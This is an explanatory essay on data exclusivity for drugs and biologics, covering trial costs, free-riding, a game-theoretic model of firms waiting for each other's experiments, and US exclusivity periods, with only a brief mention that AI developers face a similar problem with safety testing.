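# Data exclusivity: property rights over costly safety and efficacy evidence, from drugs to AI

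## Why safety and efficacy evidence invites free-riding

Data exclusivity is a legal period during which a regulator may not use one company's test results to approve another company's product unless the first company agrees. It applies to products that need official approval before sale, chiefly medicines, pesticides and some other chemicals. To get approval, a company submits safety and efficacy evidence, meaning test results that show how dangerous the product is and whether it works. The originator is the company that paid for and submitted the first full set of tests. A follow-on applicant, such as a generic drug maker, later asks the regulator to accept those tests in place of new ones. This use of earlier results is called reliance.

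Relying on another company's test results saves money and spares patients and laboratory animals a second round of testing. It also lets a competitor benefit from evidence without sharing its cost, which economists call free-riding. A company that expects free-riding may decide not to run the tests. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, because developers of the most capable models pay for safety tests whose results other developers could use.

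### What it costs to test a drug

A drug candidate goes through laboratory and animal studies, then clinical trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for the right dose in patients, and phase 3 measures the effect in a much larger group. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) put the average phase 1 trial at 51 participants and the average phase 3 trial at 630. Using prices from trial contracts, they estimated that taking one drug through all three phases costs $117 million on average, including $89 million for phase 3.

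Most candidate drugs fail, and revenue from the few that succeed has to cover the cost of the rest. The legal scholar Talha Syed reports in *Does Pharma Need Patents?* (2025) that about one candidate compound in a thousand reaches clinical trials, and that 10% to 20% of the drugs that enter trials are approved. The success rates that Sertkaya and colleagues used for each phase multiply to 12.5%. Counting the failures raises their estimate of the average cost per new drug from $172.7 million to $515.8 million. Adding the cost of capital (the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime) brings it to $879.3 million.

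Other estimates differ a good deal. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed ten firms about 106 drugs and estimated a cost of $1.395 billion per approved drug, including failures, or $2.558 billion with the cost of capital. Outside researchers cannot check what the firms reported. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, avoided that problem by comparing the published research spending of 268 firms with the number of months that patients spent in the firms' trials. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, they found a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion, including failures and the cost of capital. The mean is a poor guide to the cost of a typical drug, because leaving out just two of the 38 drugs cut it by about a quarter.

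Clinical trials are the largest cost of drug development in each of the following estimates. They make up around 70% in the studies by DiMasi and his co-authors, which the industry prefers. Syed describes this as a share of cost including the cost of capital, but it looks more like a share of cash spending. Sertkaya and colleagues borrowed the ratio of laboratory to trial spending from the same studies. In their estimates, trials account for 69% of the total including failures, but excluding regulatory review and research after approval. Adding the cost of capital lowers the share to 57%, because laboratory spending comes earlier and so takes longer to earn a return. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a higher share among small firms, with a median of 82.9% of investment falling in the trial phase, which lasted a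 median of 7.9 years up to approval.

### What it costs to use the results again

A generic manufacturer can show that its version of a drug is bioequivalent, meaning that it behaves in the body as the original does, instead of showing again that the drug works. The regulator then infers that the generic is equally safe and effective. Diependaele, Cockbain and Sterckx (2016), in *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World*, point out that this inference rests on the originator's trial data even if the generic manufacturer never sees the data.

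Any number of companies can use the same test results, since a second company's use takes nothing away from the first company's copy. Economists call this property nonrivalry. The tests are also a sunk cost. The company spends the money before it sells a single unit and can recover it only by later pricing above the cost of production, as Frech, Pauly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pharmaceutical Pricing and R&D as a Global Public Good*. Competition from a company with no testing costs to recover pushes the price down towards production cost and eliminates that margin.

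In many industries, a head start, a known brand and some secrecy often let the first company earn back its investment before imitators catch up. Syed argues that drugs are different because regulators require the first manufacturer to run trials and then let later ones rely on them, which raises the first manufacturer's costs and lowers its imitators'. Although he does not object to either rule, he argues that together they create a need for some special reward, which would be much weaker if every manufacturer had to run its own trials or if none did.

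### The losses on either side

Suppose an originator develops velotrine, a hypothetical drug with no patent. The trials, including those of failed candidates, cost $400 million. A course of treatment costs $100 to make and sells for $1,100, and 80,000 patients buy it each year. The originator therefore earns $80 million a year above production cost and, ignoring interest, needs five years to recover the cost of the trials. At a price of $100, 100,000 patients would buy the drug each year. A rival can prepare a bioequivalence study for $5 million, and the regulator takes one year to review an application.

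If rivals can rely on the originator's trials immediately and without paying, the first rival applies the day the originator's drug is approved and starts selling a year later. Once several rivals are on the market, the price falls to about $100. The originator has earned only $80 million of the $400 million it needs to recover, and it will not earn the rest. A company that foresees this does not start the trials, so no patient gets velotrine.

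If rivals may not rely on the trials, velotrine exists but costs $1,100. Each year 20,000 patients who would have paid the production cost go without it. Their going without is strictly waste, because the evidence already exists and treating them would use up none of it. The other 80,000 pay $1,000 more than they otherwise would. That extra money is a transfer to the originator rather than waste, although it may be a heavy burden on patients or their insurers. Once the originator has recovered its $400 million, each further year of protection harms patients as much as before and was not needed to pay for the trials.

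Diependaele and colleagues think the industry exaggerates the danger that too few tests will be run. They note that an originator is first on the market anyway, that patents already reward many drugs, and that 55 drugs each sold for more than $1 billion in the United States in 2013. They also found hardly any empirical research on whether data exclusivity leads to more innovation. Frech and colleagues cite a series of studies in which research spending and the number of new drugs rise with expected revenue. Those studies make it hard to believe that companies would keep paying for trials with no prospect of recovering the money. But they concern drug revenue in general, and do not show how many years of exclusivity are enough, or whether a drug with a long patent needs any.

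Companies also complain that it is unfair for a competitor to gain an unearned advantage by using their trials. Diependaele and colleagues reply that most economic and scientific activity builds on earlier work, and that data exclusivity only postpones the free ride. Even if the advantage were unfair, they add, the competitor could pay compensation rather than be kept out of the market. This last reply seems the strongest of the three, because a complaint that competitors don't share the cost of trials is a reason to have them share it.

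### Repeated tests

A rival that may not rely on the originator's results can in principle run its own trials. For velotrine, these would cost another $400 million and produce no new knowledge about whether the drug works. They would also do harm. *Monopolizing Clinical Trial Data* objects that patients in control groups would go without a medicine already known to be effective, for purely commercial reasons. Phase 1 would expose healthy people to side effects, and some phase 2 patients would receive a dose that the original trials had already shown to be wrong. With pesticides and chemicals, much of the repeated testing is done on animals.

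An ethics committee is unlikely to approve such a trial, and few generic manufacturers could afford it. The bar on reliance therefore usually causes delay and seldom leads to a second set of human trials. Animal tests face less of an obstacle, so duplication is the greater worry there.

### Four ways to capture some of the value

Appropriation means the producer of evidence captures some of the value the evidence has for others. A company can do this by keeping the results secret or by holding a patent on the product. The law can also give the company an exclusive right, which lets it forbid a use, or a compensation right, which entitles it to payment for a use it cannot forbid. Lawyers call the second a liability rule.

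| Method | What it forbids | For how long | Whether the evidence becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Theft or leaking of the results | As long as the secret holds | No |
| Patent | Making, using or selling the invention | Usually 20 years from application | The invention does; the trial results need not |
| Exclusive right over test data | Reliance without the holder's consent | A fixed number of years, usually from approval | It can, and the right survives |
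| Compensation right over test data | Reliance without payment | As long as the law requires payment | It can, and the right survives |

Secrecy works badly for regulated products. The originator must give its results to the regulator, who can then use them to approve a rival's product without showing them to the rival. Secrecy also keeps doctors and independent researchers from checking the evidence, which is a loss even when no competitor plans to enter the market.

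A patent rewards trials only indirectly, by keeping copies of the product off the market. Syed, who distinguishes knowledge of a compound from knowledge of its effects in people, notes that companies typically apply for the patent before they have any clinical data. The 20-year term starts at filing, and often half of it or more has passed before the drug goes on sale.

Data exclusivity stops competitors from relying on a company's trial data to win approval for their own products. Unlike a patent, it needs no application early in development, it can cover a drug that is too old or too obvious to patent, and a competitor cannot have it struck down in court. Diependaele and colleagues count all of this against it, and add that most versions have no exception for public emergencies. The same features make it cheap and dependable for the originator. It also removes one reason for a company to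 hide its trial reports, the risk of losing its market, because the company can publish them and still stop a rival from using them to win approval.

Under a compensation right, a rival may rely on the originator's data at once, and any dispute is over how much it must pay. The companies can negotiate the amount, or an arbitrator or the regulator can set it. A very low payment leaves the originator in much the same position as free reliance would. If the payment is so high that no rival can afford to enter, the compensation right has the same effect as a right to forbid reliance.

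### Reading, relying and selling

People often use "data protection" for three different prohibitions: on reading the originator's data, on relying on it, and on selling a rival product. A competitor's options with velotrine depend heavily on which prohibition is in force. Suppose that only one applies in each case, and that it lasts eight years from the originator's approval.

Suppose the regulator keeps the trial reports confidential, so the rival cannot read them. The rival can still submit its $5 million study on the first day, because the regulator relies on the file it already holds. The rival starts selling after one year, by which time the originator has earned $80 million, the same as it would have with no bar on reading.

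Data exclusivity bars a rival from relying on the originator's trial reports to get its copy of velotrine approved. The reports may still be public, and the rival's scientists may use what they learn from them to design a better drug. To sell a copy, the rival can wait, apply after eight years and start selling after nine, by which time the originator has earned $720 million. Or it can spend $400 million on its own trials. If those take six years and review takes one, it enters two years sooner. Even if it took all the originator's customers at the old price, those two years would bring in only $160 million, so it waits.

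*A bar on selling*, or market protection, is a period in which a rival may not sell its product even if the regulator has approved it. Under an eight-year bar, the rival applies on the first day, relies on the originator's trials, gets approval after one year and waits seven more years to sell. It enters the market a year earlier than under a bar on relying of the same length, because the review is already complete. By then the originator has earned $640 million. Legislators have to decide whether such a bar also stops a rival that paid for its own trials. If it does, it protects the originator's market and no longer has much to do with free-riding.

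Diependaele and colleagues distinguish three ways of relying on an originator's data. A rival can submit the data as part of its own application, a regulator can look up the originator's file, or a regulator can simply note that it, or a regulator abroad, has already found the drug acceptable. A law that prohibits only submitting copied data leaves the other two routes open, and velotrine's rival would again be on sale after a year.

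A compensation right could instead let rivals rely on the trials at once but require them to pay the originator $500 for every course they sell. Suppose they enter after a year, competition lowers the price to about $600, and 90,000 patients a year buy the drug. The originator then earns $45 million a year from these payments and from its own sales at the same margin. It recovers its $400 million after about eight years instead of five. In the meantime, 10,000 patients a year go without velotrine, compared with 20,000 under an exclusive right.

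## A model in which copiers pay the first experimenter

The originator of velotrine had to worry about rivals copying its drug without testing anything themselves. A different problem arises when two companies each have a drug to test and each would rather see the other's result first. Both may delay, even if they are willing to run a trial eventually. Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (2011) modeled this waiting game in *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation* and found that the delay can disappear if a company that copies a success has to pay the company that achieved it.

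Economists already knew that companies may experiment too little when they can learn from one another. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, treated the results of experiments as a public good that others can free-ride on. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, showed that free-riding keeps experimentation inefficiently low when decisions depend only on current beliefs about the odds. Acemoglu and his co-authors used a simpler set-up, in which one success shows that a project works, and asked what a patent would change. They trace the usual defence of patents, that monopoly profits reward invention, to Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Kitch among others, and argue that patents can also stop companies from waiting for each other to experiment.

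### Two companies, two projects

The two companies, Aster and Birch, each have one project of their own, say different compounds for the same disease, and each project succeeds with probability p. At any moment a company can test its project, copy the other company's success, or wait. Everyone sees whether a test succeeded. Testing or copying irreversibly commits a company's money and staff, so a company whose test fails cannot then copy its rival.

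The present value of all future profits from a success is Π1 for a company that uses it alone, and Π2 for each company if both use it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that Π1 > Π2 > pΠ1. The innovator therefore loses when its rival copies, and copying a proven success is worth more than testing an unproven project, whose expected value is pΠ1. In the basic version a test costs no money, but a company that tests gives up the chance to copy.

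Suppose Π1 is $100 million, Π2 is $80 million and p is 0.5. The assumption holds, since 100 is more than 80 and 80 is more than 50.

### Why neither wants to start

Suppose Aster tests and Birch waits. Half the time Aster succeeds, Birch copies the success, and each company gets $80 million. The other half of the time Aster gets nothing. Birch then tests its own project and has an even chance of $100 million, which Aster can no longer share. The expected profits are:

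- Aster, which tests first: pΠ2 = $40 million
- Birch, which waits: pΠ2 + (1 − p)pΠ1 = 40 + 25 = $65 million

If both test at once, neither can copy and each expects $50 million. So if Birch is about to test, Aster gains by waiting a moment, because it then expects $65 million. If Birch will never test, Aster should test now, because it expects $40 million from testing and nothing from waiting.

Aster could test immediately while Birch waits, or the reverse. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own decision. But both companies want to be the one that waits, and the model doesn't determine which one will. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore think it more natural to look for an equilibrium in which the companies behave alike. In that equilibrium, each company's test date is random, with the same chance of a test in every period until one of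 them acts. If both planned to test on the same fixed date, each would want to wait until just after the other had tested.

That chance has to make the other company indifferent between testing now and waiting. By waiting a year, Aster forgoes a year's return on $40 million, which at a 5% discount rate is $2 million. If Birch tests in the meantime, Aster's expected profit rises by $25 million, from $40 million to $65 million. The cost and the benefit balance when Birch tests at a rate of 0.08 a year, because 0.08 × 25 = 2. The general formula is

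λ = rΠ2 / ((1 − p)Π1),

where λ is each company's testing rate and r is the discount rate. With two companies, the first test arrives at a rate of 0.16 a year, so it takes 6.25 years on average. There is a one-in-five chance that neither company has tested anything after ten years.

Since each company is willing to test immediately for an expected $40 million, their combined expected profit is $80 million. It would be $100 million if both tested immediately, and $105 million if one tested immediately and the other copied any success. Delay therefore costs them an expected $25 million, almost a quarter of that $105 million.

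A larger reward for a sole seller lengthens the wait. If Π1 rises to $120 million, the average wait grows from 6.25 to 7.5 years. Only a company that waited and saw its rival fail can earn Π1, because if the first company succeeds, its rival copies it. More competitors also lengthen the wait. If there are ten companies, and a success is still worth $80 million to each however many copy it, the average wait before the first test is 11.25 years.

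### A payment from the copier

Acemoglu and colleagues then suppose that a company that copies a success must pay the innovator a fixed amount, η. The payment raises the value of going first to p(Π2 + η) and lowers the value of waiting to p(Π2 − η) + (1 − p)pΠ1.

| Payment ($ million) | Expected profit from going first | Expected profit from waiting for the rival's test | Average time to first test | Combined expected profit | Does the other company copy a success? |
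|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 6.25 years | 80 | Yes |
| 10 | 45 | 60 | 3.3 years | 90 | Yes |
| 20 | 50 | 55 | 1 year | 100 | Yes |
| 27 | 53.5 | 51.5 | None | 105 | Yes |
| 35 | 50 | 50 | None | 100 | No |

With a payment of $27 million, Aster would rather test now than wait for Birch to do it. If Birch is already testing, Aster would rather wait, because waiting is worth $51.5 million and testing at the same time is worth $50 million. So one company tests immediately and the other copies any success. The companies still have to settle who goes first, but the difference in value between testing first and waiting has fallen from $25 million to $2 million.

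The payment must be at least (1 − p)Π1/2, or $25 million here, to make going first as good as waiting. It must also be less than Π2 − pΠ1, or $30 million. Above that, a copier would keep less than the $50 million it could expect from its own project, so both companies test at once and nobody copies.

Aster loses $20 million if it is copied, the difference between 100 and 80, and a payment that only covers this loss still leaves an average delay of a year. Waiting lets a company learn whether its rival's project works before committing to anything, which is valuable even if it has to compensate the rival for copying.

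### Why a subsidy is less reliable

A government could instead pay any company that runs a test. With a subsidy of $20 million, going first is worth $60 million. But the value of waiting also rises, to $75 million, because if the rival's test fails, the company that waited can test its own project and collect the subsidy. The first test still happens only after an average of 2.5 years. Once the subsidy reaches $30 million, there is an equilibrium in which both companies test at once and neither copies. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that no subsidy guarantees the best outcome, and they extend the argument to subsidies for successful projects.

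A payment from the copier works better than a subsidy because it depends on what the other company does. Aster receives the payment only if Birch waits and copies, and Birch loses what Aster gains, whereas a subsidy gives money to both companies.

In this example, however, a subsidy does not do much worse than making copiers pay. A $29 million subsidy cuts the average delay to about a year and a half, and a subsidy large enough to make both companies test reduces their combined profit by only $5 million from the possible $105 million. The result also applies only to subsidies open to any company that tests. A government could instead remove the delay by contracting with one company to finish its trial by a set date, but it would have to choose the company and find the money, which it does not have to do when copiers pay.

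### When each company knows only its own odds

So far both companies have known that each project has a 50% chance of success. In practice, a company has laboratory results that its rival has not seen. Acemoglu and colleagues also study a version in which each company knows the odds of its own project but not its rival's.

A company whose chance of success is at least Π2/Π1, or 80% here, would rather test its own project than copy, and it tests immediately. A company with a lower chance waits, and the lower its chance, the longer it waits. Suppose each company's chance is equally likely to be anything from zero to 60%. If its rival has not tested first, a company with a 50% chance tests after 2.1 years, and one with a 30% chance tests after 9.8 years. If a copier must pay the first experimenter $20 million, those waits fall to about two months and 2.3 years.

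That payment equals the innovator's loss from being copied, so the rival copies only when doing so increases their combined profit. Some delay remains. A higher payment shortens it but leads some companies to test weak projects when they should have copied. When companies have private information, therefore, one payment usually cannot achieve both prompt testing and the right amount of copying. Acemoglu and colleagues still find that combined profit is higher with a payment than without one, unless both projects are very weak.

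Waiting also has a benefit, because the company with the better project goes first. A government that did not know the odds and told one company at random to start would lose that benefit. In an example where the odds are spread evenly between zero and Π2/Π1, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the waiting game is better than a random choice if Π2/Π1 is above about 0.895, and worse if it is lower.

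### Evidence that companies wait

Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, measured this kind of delay in North Sea drilling from 1964 to 1990. A company that drills a test well learns something about the surrounding blocks, which may belong to competitors. Well results stayed confidential for about five years, but Hodgson estimated that companies still had a 64% chance of learning a rival's result. When he simulated companies that expected no one else to drill any further, and so had nothing to wait for, exploration happened about a year and a half earlier and the industry's undiscounted surplus rose by 52%.

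No policy could create those beliefs, so the 52% measures the loss from waiting rather than how much a law could recover. When Hodgson simulated different confidentiality periods, the industry did better with 7.5 years than with five, because companies waited less for each other's results. It did better still with no confidentiality, because companies stopped drilling where others had already found nothing. He did not simulate paying the company that drilled, which might have rewarded it while allowing immediate disclosure. He says the release of clinical trial data involves a similar trade-off.

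The evidence from laboratory games is less favourable. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) had groups of four players search a map for treasures hidden in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320 points and showed roughly where the other two were, each worth 80. In one version only the finder could use that information, and in the other everyone could. Their theory predicted more searching for first treasures when the finder had exclusive use, but players put more effort into searching overall when everyone could use a discovery. Lampert and colleagues suggest that people give too little weight to rare events, so a bigger prize for an unlikely discovery motivates them less than it should. In the earlier experiments they review, protection either reduced innovation or made little difference.

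Drug companies with departments for forecasting returns may not share that bias. The players also couldn't be paid when someone else used their discovery, so the experiment is better evidence against relying on exclusive rights than against payments. It also casts some doubt on the assumption that people calculate the odds correctly, which the waiting game depends on.

Regulators can give companies a further reason to wait. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2016) found that the pioneers of new kinds of medical device spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in regulatory approval than later entrants. Earlier studies of drugs had found an advantage for early entrants, so drug pioneers may not face this extra delay.

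### How closely this resembles data exclusivity

Acemoglu and colleagues call their arrangement a patent system, but also describe the payment as a compulsory licence fee. The innovator cannot stop its rival from copying, so it has a right to compensation but not to exclusivity. Their arrangement is closer to American pesticide law, which lets rivals rely on test data if they pay, than to data exclusivity for drugs.

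A ban can have a similar effect if the companies negotiate a licence. If Aster succeeds and can forbid copying, Birch would pay up to $30 million for permission, since its own project is worth $50 million. Together the companies earn $160 million with a licence and an expected $150 million without one, so they have reason to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a weaker right, which the innovator has to enforce by suing for damages. The negotiated fee then depends on the chance of winning and the size of the award. If courts award only the $20 million that Aster loses, the fee will be at most $20 million, too low to remove the delay.

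The paper does not model temporary bans on copying, such as data exclusivity. Suppose profits arrive evenly over time, the companies do not negotiate, and Birch may not copy a success for eight years. The ban raises the value of Aster's success from $80 million to about $87 million and lowers the value of Birch's copy from $80 million to $54 million. Birch loses about $26 million and Aster gains less than $7 million, whereas a payment would give Aster everything that Birch lost. The ban shortens the average delay before the first test to about two years. With these numbers, only a ban longer than 9.4 years removes the delay, and it also ends the copying because Birch then prefers to test its own project.

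The example assumes that copying leaves most of the profit intact. If a copied success were worth only $60 million to each company, their combined profit would be highest when both tested at once. A payment above $10 million would make copying unattractive, so both would test at once. In the model, something close to an exclusive right is therefore better when copying destroys a lot of profit, and a moderate payment is better when it does not.

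However, much of the profit that companies lose to copying goes to buyers as lower prices. Acemoglu and colleagues add these gains to company profits. If the gains are large enough, companies and buyers together are better off when one company tests and the other copies, even if each company earns only $60 million from a shared success. But a payment would have to be at least $25 million to remove the delay and less than $10 million to keep the copying, so no payment between the companies can do both when most of the benefit of copying goes to buyers.

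Generic competition is a more extreme case. With several rivals on the market, a success like velotrine is worth almost nothing to its originator, which violates the assumption that Π2 is greater than pΠ1. A typical generic manufacturer also has no project of its own to test, so it doesn't choose between testing and copying. The model therefore describes two research companies with competing compounds better than it describes an originator and a generic manufacturer.

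The treatment of costs is less of a problem, because expensive trials can produce the same waiting game even when a failed company can copy. In the basic model, tests are free and companies wait because a failed company cannot copy. In practice, a drug company whose own compound failed could probably still launch a generic. If tests were free and copying after a failure cost nothing, Aster and Birch would each expect $60 million whoever went first, so neither would have a reason to wait. But if each trial cost $20 million, going first would be worth $40 million and waiting $50 million, because the company that waited would often avoid paying for a trial. The average delay would then be 2.5 years.

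To set the payment, a regulator would have to know the odds of success and the profits with and without copying. The acceptable range in the example, from $25 million to just under $30 million, is narrow and moves with the odds. If the true chance of success is 40%, the range is $30 million to $40 million, and if it is 55%, the range is $22.5 million to $25 million. A payment of $27 million would fall outside both ranges. Small errors lose the companies little money, though. With even odds, a payment of either $20 million or $35 million leaves them with a combined $100 million, only $5 million below the best result. The calculation leaves out patients who wait longer for a drug and volunteers in trials that copying would have made unnecessary, so an error could do more harm than these figures show.

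The model's most serious mismatch with safety evidence is that the payment rewards only successes. Suppose Aster's trial shows that its compound damages the liver and that Birch's similar compound probably does too. Birch can drop its project and save the cost of a trial, but it owes Aster nothing because there is no success to copy. This cannot happen in the model, where one company's failure is no evidence about the other's odds. Everyone in the model also learns of a failure immediately, whereas real companies often have good reason to hide one.

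Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model two companies that hide their failures from each other. Both start on a risky line of research, and one that reaches a dead end can secretly switch to a safer line with a lower return. It keeps quiet because it benefits while its rival wastes time. The rival may keep working on a project that cannot succeed, or it may take a long silence as a bad sign and abandon one that would have worked. Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect contributions from both companies and pay them for disclosing dead ends promptly.

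A right to payment for information does not by itself solve this. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, studied oil companies that can bargain over the information their wells provide to others. Clear property rights in that information could correct a shortage of drilling, but they did not correct excessive drilling, because companies still had an incentive to conceal their private information.

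## American exclusivity periods for new drugs and biologics

In the United States, a generic drug maker can rely on an originator's trials without paying for them, but it must first wait, usually for five years. Congress set these terms in the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, known as the Hatch-Waxman Act.

Since 1962, companies have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy such a drug generally had to run its own trials or find adequate published studies, and few companies did. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created the abbreviated new drug application, in which a generic maker shows that its product is bioequivalent to the original. Lietzan (2016), in *The Myths of Data Exclusivity*, notes that an abbreviated application may cost no more than a few million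 dollars. In return, the act gave originators a waiting period before generic makers could apply, and longer patents to make up for some of the time spent on testing and review. Generics rose from 13% of American prescriptions in 1983 to 84% in 2012.

### Celebrex, date by date

The arthritis drug Celebrex (celecoxib) shows how the waiting period works. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* gives the dates when the drug was approved, when its main protection ended and when generics arrived. The other dates are the earliest or latest that the FDA's rules allowed.

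| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 1998 | The FDA approves Celebrex and the five-year period begins |
| 31 December 2002 | A generic maker may apply if it challenges a patent |
| 31 December 2003 | Any generic maker may apply |
| 30 June 2006 | Latest end of the automatic hold on approval if the patent owner sues a challenger |
| 30 November 2013 | The key patent expires |
| 30 May 2014 | A six-month extension for studies in children ends |
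| December 2014 | Generic versions go on sale |

Celebrex qualified for five years of exclusivity because its active ingredient was new. During such a period, the FDA regulation *New drug product exclusivity* (eCFR) bars anyone from submitting an application that relies on the originator's trials to seek approval for a drug with the same active moiety, the part of the molecule that produces the effect. A generic maker therefore could not avoid the wait by selling a different salt of celecoxib.

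The wait to apply falls to four years if the generic maker claims that a patent is invalid or that its product does not infringe it. The U.S. Code requires the challenger to give the patent owner the factual and legal basis for its claim. If the owner sues within 45 days, the FDA must withhold approval during the case, for up to seven and a half years after it approved the original drug, so the challenger may not be able to sell its product any sooner.

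Data exclusivity determined when rivals could first challenge Celebrex's patents, but it expired almost ten years before the key patent did. Such gaps are common. *Market Exclusivity Length for Drugs with New Generic or Biosimilar Competition, 2012-2018* (2020) found that 264 small-molecule (chemically synthesized) drugs had been on sale for a median of 14.4 years before generics arrived. The five-year period matters most for a drug whose patent is weak, nearly over or missing. Review time then extends the wait beyond five years, as in the velotrine example.

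A rival that runs its own full trials does not have to wait for the exclusivity period to end, but the Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that trials cost so much that the effect may be the same as a complete ban on competition. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model*, an account of the company M4K Pharma, notes that the United States and several other large markets apply the exclusivity even when a company's data are public.

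### What earns each period

The five-year period depends on whether the ingredient is new, so a company that spent $50 million on trials gets the same protection as one that spent $500 million.

Three-year exclusivity is more closely tied to evidence. A company can earn it by testing an already approved ingredient for a new use, dose or form. It must submit new trials in people, and studies that only measure how the body absorbs the drug do not count. The trials must also be essential to approval, which the FDA takes to mean that no other available data could support it. The company must have sponsored the trials or substantially supported them, for example by paying at least half the cost. Buying non-exclusive rights to a finished trial is not enough. During the three years, the FDA may accept and review a generic maker's application, but it may not approve the change that the new trials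 supported. It can still approve a generic for the older uses.

Biologics are large molecules, mostly proteins, made in living cells. Because two manufacturers cannot make exactly the same molecule, the FDA approves copies as biosimilars, based on evidence that they are very close to the original. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gives a new biologic twelve years of exclusivity from its first approval. A biosimilar maker may apply after four years, but the FDA may not approve its product until the twelve years are over. This leaves eight years for review, so a biosimilar can be ready for sale when the period ends.

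Orphan exclusivity, created by the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, covers drugs for rare diseases, generally those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. For seven years the FDA may not approve another company's version of the same drug for the same use, even if that company has run every trial itself. Exceptions include cases where the second version is clinically superior or the first company cannot supply enough. This is a form of market protection, although Diependaele and colleagues describe it as data exclusivity, and preventing free-riding cannot be the reason for it. The usual justification is that a rare disease has too few patients to support the cost of developing a drug, let alone a second seller.

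The measured benefit of the seven years is modest. *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, a review, cites one study in which orphan exclusivity added 0.8 to 0.9 years of protection and outlasted patents for one drug in seven. In another study, which covered 160 drugs that the FDA approved between 1985 and 2014 but excluded biologics, it outlasted patents for a third of the drugs. Its authors thought that high prices, lower development costs and the Act's other incentives contributed more than exclusivity to the growing number of orphan drugs.

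The paediatric extension adds six months to a drug's existing patents and exclusivities if the company carries out studies in children that the FDA has requested in writing. Celebrex had net American sales of $1.9 billion in the year before generics arrived, so six more months was worth roughly $970 million in sales. The reward depends on the drug's sales, which are mostly to adults, and not on what the studies cost. *Six-Month Market Exclusivity Extensions To Promote Research Offer Substantial Returns* (2017) finds that many companies have profited from the extension.

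A company earns the paediatric extension even if its studies show that the drug does not work in children. The extension therefore avoids the problem in the waiting game between Aster and Birch, where only a success earned a payment. But a company has little or no reason to do the studies if the drug has few sales or no remaining protection, however useful the results would be.

| Exclusivity | What earns it | Length | Effect on a rival that relies on the originator's trials | Can a rival enter with its own full trials? |
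|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entity | Approval of a drug with a new active moiety | 5 years, or 4 with a patent challenge | It may not apply | Yes |
| New clinical investigation | New human trials that were essential to approval | 3 years | It may apply, but the FDA may not approve the change | Yes |
| Biologic | First approval of a new biologic | 12 years | It may apply after 4 years and win approval after 12 | Yes |
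| Orphan | Approval for a rare disease | 7 years | The FDA may not approve the same drug for the same use | No |
| Paediatric | Studies in children that the FDA requested | 6 months extra | Existing protection lasts longer | Depends on the protection it extends |

These are the main periods, but the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress* lists 16 exclusivities in all. The FDA's regulation on the five- and three-year periods was still in force in August 2026 and had not been amended since October 2016. That month, the FDA also listed those two periods at five and three years, along with seven years for orphan drugs and six months for paediatric studies.

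### How long biologics need

Before Congress settled on 12 years for biologics, legislators proposed periods ranging from zero to 14 years. Those who wanted a long period argued that patents protect biologics poorly. A biosimilar has to be similar to the original drug, not identical, so its maker may be able to change the product enough to avoid a patent while still relying on the originator's trials. Patents on biologics also tend to cover a feature of a protein or a way of producing it, seldom the whole molecule.

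Grabowski, Long and Mortimer (2008), in *Data Exclusivity Periods for Biologics*, defended an estimate Grabowski had published earlier that year of how long an average biologic must be on sale to repay its development costs, including failures and the cost of capital. He assumed that production, marketing and administration cost half of sales revenue, and calculated 12.9 years if investors require a return of 11.5% a year above inflation, and 16.2 years if they require 12.5%.

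A hypothetical biologic shows why such a small change matters. Suppose its development costs, with interest, come to $1.2 billion on the day of approval. It then brings in $360 million a year in sales, and half of that, $180 million, is left at the end of each year to repay investors. If investors require a return of 11.5%, repayment takes 13.4 years. At 12.5% it takes 15.2 years, and at 15% the investors are never repaid, because the return due on $1.2 billion is already $180 million a year. If the required return is 10% and 60% of sales is left for investors instead of half, repayment takes only 8.5 years.

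Alex Brill, a critic of Grabowski's estimate, used those last two figures, 10% and 60%. He also assumed that the originator would keep earning money after biosimilars arrived. He had biosimilars taking 10% of the market in their first year and 35% by their fourth, with prices falling by 20% at first and 40% later. Brill concluded that an originator with seven years of exclusivity would break even in just over ten years.

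Grabowski and colleagues replied that Brill had combined the price cuts and profit margins incorrectly, and that young companies financed by venture capital pay far more than 10% for capital. His 60% margin came from six of the most profitable biotech companies, and Amgen and Genentech made up 67% of the weight. They added that Grabowski's own estimate was in some ways too short because it excluded the worst-selling fifth of biologics and assumed that companies would not need new factories, which can cost $250 million or more. PhRMA, the large drug companies' trade association, paid for part of their work, and Noonan (2009) reports that opponents therefore questioned Grabowski's impartiality.

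The objection to Brill's margin is a good one, because an average for the most successful companies is a poor guide to a typical investment. But even with the right figures, the time to break even does not show how much exclusivity an originator needs. Patents may keep rivals away for longer, and an originator continues to make sales after rivals arrive. Companies that expect longer protection may compete by spending more on research, and would then need longer to recover their costs. The calculation also leaves out what patients and insurers pay, so it cannot show whether the extra years are worth having.

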